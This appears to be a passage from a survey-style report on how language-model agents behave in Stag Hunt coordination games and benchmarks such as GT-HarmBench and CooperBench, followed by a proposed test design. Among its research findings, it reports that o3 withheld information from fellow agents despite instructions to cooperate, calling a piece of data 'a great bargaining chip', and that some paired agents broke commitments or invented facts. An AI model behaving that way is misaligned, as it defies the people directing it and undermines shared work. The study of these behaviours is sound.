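The high scores are still surprising for a game that requires 94% confidence in nine others. The published prompt may have made the game look easier than it was, because it states that at least ten agents must choose stag but not that the group has only ten. An agent that imagined a group of 15 would think the hunt could succeed even if five players chose hare, so it would need much less confidence in each player. It could discover its mistake if a hunt failed when only one or two players had chosen hare, but a group that succeeded from the start would never find out.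 The silent prompt in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* also omitted the group's size, and it produced the highest success rates in that paper.

Links did affect the agents' choices. Ilami and Heydari measured whether an agent's next choice moved towards what it had seen particular agents do, allowing for its own previous choice. In the Stag Hunt, an agent was about 66 percentage points more likely to hunt stag after seeing all the agents it watched hunt stag than after seeing them all hunt hare. The choices of unwatched agents made almost no difference. Watched agents had a stronger effect in the Stag Hunt than in any of the other five games.

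In a public goods game, where each agent gains by contributing less, the group's score fell from 9,299 with no links between agents to 5,514 with every possible link, as agents imitated each other's low contributions. The barbell layout scored 30% below the hub. In the Stag Hunt, the barbell had the highest score, though the differences between layouts could be due to chance.

Copying can look like trust, and it gives the same result in a group that is already hunting stag, but it is a poor guide when everyone has to take part. With 40 links, an agent watches four of the other nine on average. Even if it were certain of those four, it would need about 90% confidence in each of the other five to justify hunting stag. All the agents were copies of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B. A more capable model might pay less attention to the agents it can watch and more to the number that chose hare.

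## GT-HarmBench: Stag Hunts written as high-stakes decisions

In the last two sections, the prompts gave the language models the payoff for each outcome in points. People who ask a model for advice usually describe a situation in words and may have no numbers to give. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle Stag Hunts and five other two-player games presented this way.

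They began with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI. GPT-5.1 did most of the work of turning its entries into games:

1. It read each entry and decided which of the six games could describe the risk. It judged that 604 entries involved strategic choices, and matched each to three games on average.
2. For each match, it wrote a story of about 300 words from each player's point of view, without game theory terms, and gave every outcome a whole-number payoff.
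3. It then graded the results for realism and for fit with the game. Cobben and colleagues kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both.

This left 1,535 scenarios, including 317 Stag Hunts. (An earlier version of the benchmark had 2,009 scenarios.) When grading the scenarios it had written, GPT-5.1 passed only 65% of the Stag Hunts, the lowest rate of the six games, compared with 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

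A short program then checked the payoffs, and all 317 Stag Hunts had the right structure. Two members of the research team also read 30 stories without the payoffs, five for each game, and named the game. They agreed on 26. The program can't check whether a story matches its payoffs, so the evidence for that comes from GPT-5.1's own grades and this small human check. The match matters because models read only the story in the main test.

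The models only give advice. The narrator, someone like a defence minister or a company executive, has to choose between two options, and the model recommends one.

### From a story to a payoff table

Here is an invented scenario that follows the benchmark's template for a Stag Hunt:

> I run the AI system that balances electricity supply in the north of the country, and another company runs the one in the south. Engineers have found that the two systems react to each other and could black out both regions in a heatwave. We each have to choose now whether to upgrade tonight or switch to manual control. If we both upgrade, the systems will share data and the danger will be over. If we both go manual, our operators can keep most of the lights on. If I go manual while the south upgrades, its system will keep sending mine requests that my operators have to deal with. If I upgrade while the south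 goes manual, my system will wait for data that never comes, and my region will probably go dark.

Upgrading is stag and manual control is hare. The payoffs for the north could be:

| | South upgrades | South goes manual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North upgrades | R = 9 | S = 1 |
| North goes manual | T = 5 | P = 7 |

The template sets P above T, so the game is a Stag Hunt only in the looser sense that Dal Bó and colleagues used. An operator who goes manual prefers that the other does too, so a promise to upgrade should be credible, as in the third of the Manchester games.

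The trust threshold is 6 / (4 + 6), or 0.6, but a model that reads only the story can't calculate it. The story gives the order of the outcomes and some idea of how bad each one is. Very different numbers fit the same order:

| R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |

An adviser might also reject the payoffs. A blackout in a heatwave can kill people, so a careful adviser might value the worst outcome at −100 instead of 1. The north would then need to be 96% sure that the south will upgrade for upgrading to be worthwhile. Recommending manual control would be sensible, but the benchmark would still count it as a failure.

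### What the models recommended

Cobben and colleagues gave the same model both versions of each story in separate prompts and paired its answers. The model succeeds only if the pair produces the highest total payoff, which in a Stag Hunt means choosing stag both times. A model that answered at random would succeed a quarter of the time.

The 15 models, all released by the end of 2025, succeeded in 61% of scenarios, compared with 62% in the earlier version. Both sides cooperated in 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas and 77% of Chicken games, where cooperating means swerving. In the Stag Hunts, both sides were advised to choose stag 57% of the time.

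That average covers a range from 20% to 85%. Cobben and colleagues also report how often the two answers formed a Nash equilibrium, which in a Stag Hunt means they matched. Subtracting the cases where both answers were stag gives the share where both were hare. The last column of the table comes from a later test in which the models saw only a payoff table.

| Model | Story: both stag | Story: both hare | Story: one of each, or no clear answer | Payoff table: both stag |
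| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 3% | 12% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 2% | 13% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 8% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 9% | 12% | 1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72% | 8% | 20% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 10% | 18% | 43% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 19% | 11% | 90% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 64% | 6% | 30% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 21% | 24% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 33% | 28% | 27% |
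| Qwen3 30B | 38% | 11% | 51% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 42% | 27% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 33% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 30% | 44% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 49% | 31% | 37% |

Some of these scores changed a lot between the two versions of the benchmark. In the earlier version, GPT-5 Mini scored 64% and Qwen3 30B scored 54%, so small differences between models in the middle of the table don't mean much.

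A better understanding of the game doesn't explain the higher scores. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to identify the type of game, GPT-5.2 was right 96% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 11% of the time. Yet Llama's advice led both players to choose stag more than twice as often as GPT-5.2's did.

The mismatched answers are surprising because both sides of a scenario face the same problem. The two players' payoffs are exact mirror images in 85% of all scenarios, and in the rest they rank in the same order. Still, Qwen3 30B gave the two sides different advice, or no clear answer, in about half of the Stag Hunts. Most of the mismatches probably come from differences in how the two sides' stories are written, in which case the model isn't basing its advice on the payoffs. Some could be chance, since the models' answers are partly random, but repeated runs mostly agreed. When Cobben and colleagues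 ran 13 of the models five times on a sample from all six games, an average of 92% of runs matched the scenario's most common pair of answers. For Qwen3 30B it was 89%.

### When hare is good advice

The score counts stag as the right answer regardless of what the other side is likely to do. In the electricity example, if the south goes manual and the north upgrades, the north gets 1 and the south gets 5. If both go manual, each gets 7. Upgrading alone is therefore worse for the north and for the two combined.

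If every mismatch was one stag and one hare, the models recommended stag about 69% of the time. If the south takes advice from one of these models, picked at random, the north should upgrade if its threshold is 0.6 and go manual if it is 0.8. Cobben and colleagues report one Stag Hunt score per model, pooled across all thresholds, so a low score could reflect sensible caution, a poor grasp of the situation or a general dislike of risk.

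Pairing a model with itself also inflates the scores of models that favour stag. The prompts contained no information about the other side's adviser, so Cobben and colleagues could combine answers from different models without rerunning them. In these mixed pairs, the average Stag Hunt score fell by 7 points. Qwen3 8B lost 22 points because it was often paired with models that had chosen hare, while DeepSeek V3.2 gained 11.

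Telling the models who was advising the other side might have changed their answers. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, report that models cooperate as much with a stranger whose choices are likely to match theirs as with a copy of themselves. This fits what Kundu and colleagues found with similarity scores.

### Changing the wording

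In 2023, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari asked how much a language model's choices depend on the structure of a game and how much on the story around it. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they wanted to measure both alignment and rational choice, and their games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, a relative of Chicken. Cobben and colleagues' results suggest the answer depends on the model and the game.

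Adding numerical payoffs to the stories led most models to make more self-interested choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of socially best outcomes across 14 models fell by 10.6 percentage points, and the share of Nash equilibria rose by 7.7. The change was largest in a few models, including the GPT-5 family, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o hardly changed.

Replacing the story with a payoff table, with options called "Action A" and "Action B", had a much stronger effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation fell from 98% to 0% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and 12 of the 14 models ended at or very near zero. But in the Stag Hunt, half the models chose stag together more often and half less often, and the average fell only from 59% to 48%.

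The two games should differ in this way if models follow the payoffs more closely without the story, because only the Prisoner's Dilemma gives them a reason to defect against a partner they trust. GPT-5 Nano never reached mutual cooperation in the bare Prisoner's Dilemma, but both sides chose stag in 52% of its bare Stag Hunts, so a general refusal to cooperate doesn't explain its defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

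The two Claude models reached a shared stag about 20 percentage points more often without the story. One possible reason is that a vivid description of failing alone makes that outcome seem worse than the same payoff shown as a low number, say 1 out of 10. No test here distinguishes this from other explanations, such as a learned habit of picking the largest payoff in a table.

Llama 3.2 3B's results show why a low stag rate can't be taken as a sign of caution. With bare payoffs, both sides chose hare in 99% of Stag Hunts. But on No Conflict, a game in which one option is better whatever the partner does, the model's score fell from 100% with the story to 0% without it. It also scored 100% on a game where the players only have to choose the same option. All of this would happen if it gave the same label every time.

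The order of the options matters too. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options in that matching game, models did 10.5 points worse on average, so part of their original success came from favouring whichever option was listed first. If a Stag Hunt story mentions the joint task first, a model with the same habit would choose it for its position and appear to be showing trust.

### Assurance in a sentence

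Cobben and colleagues also added a sentence or two to each story to see what would improve the outcome. They tested five such additions on six models, with four wordings of each. In the electricity example, the additions would tell the north:

- **Message.** The south says it intends to upgrade.
- **Contract.** The south has signed a binding agreement to upgrade.
- **Penalties.** Both companies have agreed to pay a fine if they go manual.
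- **Payment.** The south will pay the north to upgrade.
- **Mediator.** A respected independent mediator privately recommends upgrading.

The message and the contract raise the north's confidence in the south. The fine and the payment lower the threshold instead. With the payoffs above, a payment of 3 for upgrading or a fine of 3 for going manual would lower it from 0.6 to 0.3. (The benchmark's prompts call the sums "substantial" or "significant" without giving amounts.)

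Averaged over all six games, every addition helped. The mediator raised the share of socially best outcomes by 31 points and the contract by only 3. But the mediator recommends the option that the benchmark counts as correct, so a model that simply does what a respected expert suggests will score well, whatever it believes about its partner. The difference therefore doesn't show that mediators provide better assurance than contracts.

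The contract's small average gain is weak evidence of its effect in Stag Hunts, because confidence that the other side will cooperate is a reason to cooperate there but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, when each side learned that the other was going to swerve, models often recommended going straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 38% with the contract and to 26% with the message.

### A battery of plain payoff games

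In April 2026, a large set of experiments took the opposite approach and left out the stories. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, with the payoffs written out as rules and the options named by letters such as J and F. The letters and their order varied at random, which guards against the kind of label habit that Llama 3.2 3B seems to have had. Two of the games are Stag Hunts:

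| | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Risky | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |

The standard game has the same payoffs as the example of the two software agents. Each game lasted ten rounds with the same partner, and the models knew this and could see every earlier choice. Sixteen models played against each other and themselves. Nine more advanced models played only against fixed programs. In the Stag Hunt, each program always chose one option, always chose the other, or alternated between them.

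Affonso reports a coordination rate pooled over six games, not how often each model chose stag. The rate is the share of rounds in which the two players' choices matched. It ranges from 62% to 85% across the 25 models, and Affonso concludes that models have converged on similar coordination behaviour.

That conclusion can't be applied to the Stag Hunt, because two players who both choose hare count as coordinated. In GT-HarmBench's Stag Hunts with stories, Grok 4.1 Fast gave matching advice in 69% of games and GPT-5 Nano in 70%, so their coordination rates would be nearly equal. But Grok advised both sides to choose stag in 20% of games, compared with 64% for GPT-5 Nano. A high coordination rate also isn't a sign of skill in Matching Pennies, one of Affonso's six games, because one player wins by matching and the other by not matching.

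We therefore don't know whether models chose stag less often in the risky game. Affonso has published every choice, so someone could check, but the two thresholds are so close that only an agent with confidence between 67% and 75% has reason to switch.

Affonso's best-known result is a much larger spread in cooperation, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from ten other games, including four Prisoner's Dilemmas and three public goods games. In most of the ten, a player can gain by taking advantage of others. The figures are a poor guide to the Stag Hunt, where GPT-5 Nano scored 52% on Cobben and colleagues' bare payoff tables.

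### Textbook answers and moral answers

A model trained on a lot of game theory may recognise a bare payoff table and repeat what textbooks say about it. The risk is greatest with standard payoffs such as 4, 3, 2 and 0. Calling the options J and F removes the words "stag" and "hare" but leaves the numbers unchanged. A model repeating a textbook could give either answer, since the textbook may describe stag as the better equilibrium for everyone and hare as the safer choice.

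Presenting a game as a story makes it harder for models to recognize, but several could still name the type of game more than 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began its reasoning about one GT-HarmBench scenario by calling it a classic coordination game, although the story didn't use that term.

A story can also prompt a model to answer on moral grounds. Cobben and colleagues used a language model to classify the written reasoning of four models across all the games. Reasoning about total welfare or fairness was more common when the outcome was socially best, and reasoning about the client's own payoff when it wasn't. That makes sense in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where an adviser must give weight to something other than the client's payoff to recommend cooperating. In a Stag Hunt, an adviser that treats cooperation as always right gives the same recommendation as one that has good reason to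 expect the partner to cooperate.

The final round of a repeated game can help show whether a model is applying a lesson from the wrong game. In Affonso's cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Defecting in the last round is sensible in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a Stag Hunt, a player whose partner has hunted stag for nine rounds gains nothing by switching to hare in the tenth. A model that switched might be applying what it had learned about Prisoner's Dilemmas, or might expect its partner to do so.

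Unfamiliar payoffs also make it harder for a model to rely on memory. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments in game theory* (2025) compares models with people over a range of payoffs, then makes predictions for games outside that range, which the original experiments had not covered. A model can't have memorised results from an experiment nobody has run. But copying people well would not make a model's trust well placed, since the volunteers in Manchester and Barcelona behaved very differently in similar games.

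GT-HarmBench could usefully keep one story and vary its payoffs. The electricity scenario could use all three sets of payoffs listed earlier, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and the prompt could give both the payoffs and the south's upgrade rate in such cases, set at 70%. Going manual would then be the better choice only at the 0.8 threshold. A model that recommended upgrading all three times would be following a fixed rule, whether from a textbook or a moral view. If the prompt left out the 70% rate, the researchers would also have to measure what the model believed about the south.

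## Designing a test of whether agents choose joint tasks

An agent can fail to cooperate even when it has no doubts about its partner. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a task in which agents lost nothing by helping, and they instructed every agent to help. Some models still left most of the work undone.

Ten copies of one model played colleagues in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company had 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent started with a different set. Each agent always had two tasks to finish, and each task needed four specific pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could make unlimited requests, and a sender kept its own copy of whatever it sent and paid nothing to send it. A finished task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it, but agents earned nothing for sending pieces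 to others. Every agent's prompt included instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others.

In Stag Hunt terms, this removes both fear and greed. A sender gets the same payoff whether or not it helps and whether or not the others do, so an agent that follows the instruction should send what others ask for, however little it trusts them.

Yadav and colleagues compared eight models with a simple program that requested, sent and submitted everything promptly. The program finished 204 tasks, which served as the ceiling. To separate inability from unwillingness, they automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system made every necessary request, and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the system truthfully answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work.

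| Tasks finished, as a share of the ceiling | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

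OpenAI's o3 did almost everything right when answers came automatically, so it was able to ask for information and submit tasks, but it did badly when it had to supply information to others. Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to answer but poor at asking. o3's private notes support the diagnosis that its problem was supplying information, since 39% of them contained language about withholding or bargaining, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no notes of this kind.

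The diagnosis is much less convincing for o3-mini. Automatic requests should have made its work easier, yet its output fell from 50% to 17%. Without automation, it had answered about 95% of requests and almost never wrote about withholding. With automatic requests, agents still had to submit their own tasks, and o3-mini submitted only 61% of those it had all the pieces for, down from 95%. The stream of requests may have distracted it. Automatic answers are also hard to interpret, because they relieve an agent of a chore as well as overriding any reluctance, and either could raise output.

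Yadav and colleagues also tried remedies. Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they sent raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. A short protocol (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) raised GPT-5 mini's output from 79 to 157. This was more than the payment achieved, even though the automation results had suggested that GPT-5 mini was unwilling to cooperate rather than unable. However, the protocol includes an instruction to send, so it could work on either problem.

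*DecArena* (2026) uses a different control for the same purpose. Its agents can help with a request, forward it to a neighbour or reject it. One condition adds a strong instruction to collaborate but no information about which neighbour has the necessary tool. If agents still fail with that instruction, reluctance is probably not the main reason.

### A feature or a fix

A Stag Hunt test has to rule out these other causes before researchers can attribute a choice to trust. Suppose they test one of the two software agents from the first section. It can do its half of a shared feature or fix a bug alone, and its partner has the same choice. The payoffs are R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, so the agent should choose the feature if its partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

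The prompt should tell the agent to maximise its own points, without advising it how. Ilami and Heydari told their ten agents that when the group coordinates on stag, "everyone earns far more than by hunting Hare". That is true, but an agent might read it as a recommendation and choose stag for that reason.

The experimenters can use a separate conversation to check whether the agent understands the game. They could ask for its payoff in each of the four outcomes, which option is better for it given each choice the partner could make, and the average payoff of each option with a partner that is 80% likely to choose the feature (3.2 for the feature and 2.8 for the fix). If the agent gets these wrong, its choice of the fix isn't evidence of caution. Asking in the same conversation as the decision could teach the agent the calculation the test is meant to detect.

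The partner should be a script with a known reliability. Three versions could choose the feature at random 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, regardless of what the agent does. At first the prompt should state the rate, so that a bad choice reflects a poor decision. An agent that has to work out the rate from experience may choose badly only because it was unlucky.

Ten earlier choices, for example, are too few to judge a partner by. A partner that chooses the feature 80% of the time will choose it six times or fewer in about 12% of such records, and a 50% partner will choose it seven times or more in about 17%. An agent that took either record at face value would then make the wrong choice. With 50 earlier choices, each kind of error occurs less than 2% of the time.

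Learning about partners is still worth testing, since agents outside a laboratory rarely know how reliable a partner is. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had a language model choose repeatedly between two peers with unknown success rates, and found that current models didn't try both enough to reliably identify the better one. An agent with this weakness might give up on the shared feature after one failure, even if it would have made the right choice when told its partner's success rate.

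### Asking for a forecast

A choice on its own doesn't reveal what the agent expected, so the experimenters should also ask how likely the partner is to choose the feature. The answer helps to identify the problem. With the 80% partner, it could mean the following:

| Agent's forecast | Agent's choice | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | Feature | Well-placed trust |
| 80% | Fix | The agent expects cooperation, so the problem is risk aversion, a habit or a failure to use the payoffs |
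| 40% | Fix | The agent underestimates its partner and acts sensibly on that estimate |
| 40% | Feature | The agent makes the right choice, but not because of its forecast |

More evidence that the partner is reliable could help in the third case but not in the second, where the agent already believes this.

The forecast and the decision should come from separate conversations with the same information. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next. With a language model, separate conversations prevent either answer from influencing the other.

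Yamin and colleagues propose two checks on whether a stated belief explains a model's decisions. The first is whether the decisions contain information missing from the belief. Suppose an agent gives every partner a 60% chance of choosing the feature, but chooses it mostly with the partners that turn out to choose it too. The agent must be responding to something that its forecasts don't include. The second check is whether decisions change when beliefs do. An agent that forecasts and chooses at random would pass the first check, because its choices contain no information, but would fail the second.

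Researchers tested models on medical diagnosis. The models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. That small discrepancy is encouraging, but a partner's choice may be harder to forecast than a disease because it can depend on what the partner expects the agent to do.

*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) found a weaker connection between beliefs and actions in games with hidden information. It asked small open models for their beliefs in a separate call after each action. On a scale where 0% is chance agreement between actions and stated beliefs and 100% is full consistency, the models scored only 5% to 24%. The prompts could explain part of the mismatch, because the belief prompt described an opponent that nobody could exploit, while the action prompt didn't describe the opponent. In the software test,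 the two prompts should be identical except for the final question.

That question should also be specific. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), which compares models' beliefs with their behaviour in a trust game, distinguishes general questions about trust from questions about how much money a player will send. The answer to "What is the probability that your partner will choose the feature?" can be compared directly with a threshold of two thirds, while the answer to "Do you trust your partner?" has no clear relation to it.

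Neither of Yamin and colleagues' checks assumes that the model values outcomes in any particular way, which is useful here because an agent might be risk-averse. If the experimenters add partners at 60%, 70% and 90%, an agent that consistently switches to the feature somewhere between 80% and 90% is using its beliefs, though it is more cautious than the points justify. An agent with no consistent switching point probably isn't using its beliefs.

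### Changing one payoff

Experimenters can test whether an agent responds to reliability by pairing it with different partners. To test whether it also responds to risk, they can change only S, the payoff for working on the feature alone. The table shows the right choice in each case.

| S | Trust threshold | 20% partner | 50% partner | 80% partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 | 0.09 | Feature | Feature | Feature |
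| 1.5 | 0.33 | Fix | Feature | Feature |
| 0 | 0.67 | Fix | Fix | Feature |
| −7 | 0.90 | Fix | Fix | Fix |

The feature is the right choice in six of the twelve cases, so an agent that always makes the same choice scores half. But an agent can score ten without looking at its partner's record, by choosing the feature whenever the threshold is below one half. It fails only in the two middle rows, where the right choice depends on the partner. The experimenters should therefore count correct answers and also check whether the agent's choice changes with the partner in those rows.

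Changing T from 3 to 5 turns the original game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating with the 80% partner still earns 3.2 on average, but defecting now earns 4.4 instead of 2.8. An agent that maximises its own payoff should therefore choose the feature with this partner in the Stag Hunt and defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it chooses the feature in both games, its behaviour in the Stag Hunt may have little to do with trust. It might be following a rule that cooperation is good, or counting its partner's payoff as well as its own.

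A partner that chooses the feature only 10% of the time can help distinguish an agent that gives both payoffs equal weight from one that always cooperates. In this Stag Hunt, an agent that weights the payoffs equally should choose the feature only if its partner does so more than one sixth of the time. It should therefore choose the fix with this partner, while an agent that always cooperates will still choose the feature.

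An agent that chooses the fix in both games, even with the 80% partner, may have mistaken the Stag Hunt for the more famous Prisoner's Dilemma, or it may just be cautious. Its forecast and its answers to the comprehension questions would help to show which.

The familiar numbers make both such mistakes and memorised correct answers more likely. Multiplying every payoff by 7 and adding 13 gives 41, 34, 27 and 13. The result looks like a different game but has the same threshold, since 14 / (7 + 14) is still two thirds. The matched Prisoner's Dilemma then differs only in having 48 in place of 34. The experimenters should also vary the names and order of the options and use several cover stories, since wording alone changed many models' choices in GT-HarmBench.

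A more demanding disguise raises R to 104 and T to 103, which leaves the threshold at two thirds. An agent that now chooses the feature with the 50% partner is probably attracted by the large number. It can't justify the choice by assuming that its partner reasons the same way, because the partner is a script that chooses at random.

### Why a cooperation rate is a bad score

The table shows what an agent would earn on average with the original payoffs if it met the three scripted partners equally often.

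| Agent's rule | 20% partner | 50% partner | 80% partner | Average payoff | Cooperation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always feature | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Always fix | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0% |
| Feature only above the threshold | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 33% |

A benchmark that reported only the cooperation rate would rank the lowest earner first. It would also rank the agent that makes every choice correctly far below an agent that ignores its partner.

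The average payoff is a better score, but the agent that follows the threshold earns only 0.13 more than one that never cooperates, because the fix is the right choice with two of the three partners and the gain with the third is 0.4. The ranking also depends on the mix of partners. If their average reliability is above two thirds, always choosing the feature beats always choosing the fix. With partners at 70%, 80% and 90%, always choosing the feature earns 3.2, the same as following the threshold, so the score couldn't distinguish an agent that cooperates blindly from one that follows the threshold. Experimenters should publish the results for each partner separately.

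The score should use the average payoffs in the table, which are calculated from the partner's known rate, instead of the points the agent happened to win. Choosing the feature with the 80% partner isn't a bad decision just because it earns nothing one time in five.

### When cooperation wins over the partner

One objection to this scoring is that it treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, when real partners may respond to what an agent does. An agent that hunts stag with an unreliable partner today may give that partner a reason to hunt stag tomorrow, but the scores above would count its first attempts as mistakes.

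The objection holds for some partners. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the partner starts with the fix, then copies whatever the agent did in the previous round. In the first round, this partner looks the same as one that chooses the fix every time.

| Agent's rule | Partner that always fixes bugs | Partner that copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always feature | 0 | 36 |
| Always fix | 20 | 20 |
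| Feature for two rounds, then continue only if the partner joined in the second | 16 | 36 |

An agent that tries the feature for two rounds loses 4 points with the first partner and gains 16 with the second, so trying it is worthwhile if at least one in five such partners is a copier. In a single round, the agent would need to be two-thirds confident that its partner was about to choose the feature. Going first can therefore be sensible with much less trust if the game continues.

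Some language models might reciprocate when another agent cooperates first. In the ten games behind the overall cooperation rates, Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated or defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% and 1.0% of the time, so cooperating first with it would probably have been wasted effort. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

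These figures don't prove that an opponent's cooperation caused the model to cooperate. An opponent that has just cooperated has often been doing so for several rounds, perhaps because the model cooperated first. Also, the Stag Hunt wasn't one of the ten games.

To measure the effect, a script could play the first three rounds against a language model, choosing the feature in a random half of the games and the fix in the rest. If the model then chooses the feature 70% of the time after the feature opening and 30% of the time after the fix opening, the script's opening choices have moved it across the threshold. If the two rates are the same, the objection doesn't apply to that model.

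A second experiment could test whether the agent's own willingness is an investment of this kind. In half the games, the prompt says that the partner can see the agent's earlier choices, and in the other half it says that the partner's choices are already fixed. An agent that is trying to win its partner over should choose the feature more often when the partner can see its choices. It should also stop trying in the last round, when its choice can't affect what the partner does later. If it still chooses the feature in that round with a partner it expects to choose the fix, its choice isn't an investment.

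### From individual choices to group success

A test that records only whether joint tasks succeed can make willing agents look uncooperative. If four agents each choose stag half the time, independently, and the task needs all four, they succeed in about 6% of rounds (0.5⁴). For the group to succeed half the time, each agent would have to choose stag in about 84% of rounds.

The same 50% stag rate can go with very different results. Four agents succeed half the time if they all choose stag in the same rounds, but never succeed if two always choose stag and the other two never do. Experimenters therefore need to report each agent's choices alongside the group's results. Where something can change a choice before it takes effect, they need to report both the original choice and the resulting action, as Liu and colleagues did.

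For the same reason, a test of individual agents shouldn't score them by their group's success. One unreliable partner could lower the score of an agent that chose stag on good evidence, and an agent that chose stag without considering the evidence could score well because its partners were dependable.

### Agents at work on real code

In a game played for points, the joint task succeeds once enough agents choose it, but in real work the agents must also do it properly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using 652 pairs of programming features from 12 open-source projects. Two agents each received one feature of a pair, worked on separate copies of the code and could send each other messages. They succeeded only if their changes could be merged and the result passed the tests for both features.

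Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages reduced conflicts between the agents' edits but didn't significantly increase success. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would change but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and attributed 32% mainly to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. In the other 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner ignored that work when writing its own code.

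They suspect distrust may be part of the reason. Developers train models to be sceptical of claims they can't check, and an agent can't see its partner's copy of the code. But the agent might equally have believed its partner's message and failed to work out what it meant for its own code. Asking each agent, in a separate conversation, what it expects its partner's changes to contain would help to distinguish these two explanations.

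CooperBench includes a solo condition, but this isn't the safe solo option of a Stag Hunt. According to CooperBench's documentation, the person running the test, rather than the agents, chooses between solo and cooperative work. An agent in a pair also has no smaller task that it could complete alone for a guaranteed reward. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents work together, but not whether they would choose to.

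Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use solo work only as a control in *The Collaboration Tax*. They gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent could usually solve with all the information, then split the information between two copies of the same model. The weakest models' success rate fell by about half when they worked in pairs. Agents in failed pairs often invented facts, accepted an answer without checking it, or didn't ask for information they lacked. Instructions aimed at these faults recovered a substantial part of the loss, so a lack of reasoning ability probably doesn't explain all of it.

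Later results on CooperBench show how much success depends on the way the work is organised. An update from CooperBench (2026) reports success rates of 51% for pairs that shared a version-control system, 56% for a single agent and 61% for a team with a leader and a shared task list. *Relic* (2026) reports 79% for its own system of two equal partners, after excluding faulty tasks. In a comparison on 47 tasks, all run with Claude Opus 4.6, the benchmark's standard pairs completed 13, a single agent 26 and Relic's pairs 28. Pairs of the same model completed more than twice as many tasks when they worked together differently, so the standard pairs' low score didn't reflect a fixed limit on the model's ability.

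*An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) criticises several other benchmarks for being unable to distinguish weak coding from duplicated work, outdated information or bad handovers. None of the studies of paired work described here lets agents choose a safe solo task instead.

Adding one would be fairly simple, but the rewards would have to take account of how often joint work fails. Suppose two agents that both attempt the feature finish it with probability s and otherwise get nothing. Attempting it together is then worth 4s to each on average, instead of 4. Some of the success rates above would change the game completely:

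| Success rate when both try | Average value of trying together | Resulting game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.0 | Both agents do better by fixing bugs |
| 51% | 2.0 | A Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 79% | 3.2 | A Stag Hunt with a threshold of 0.92 |

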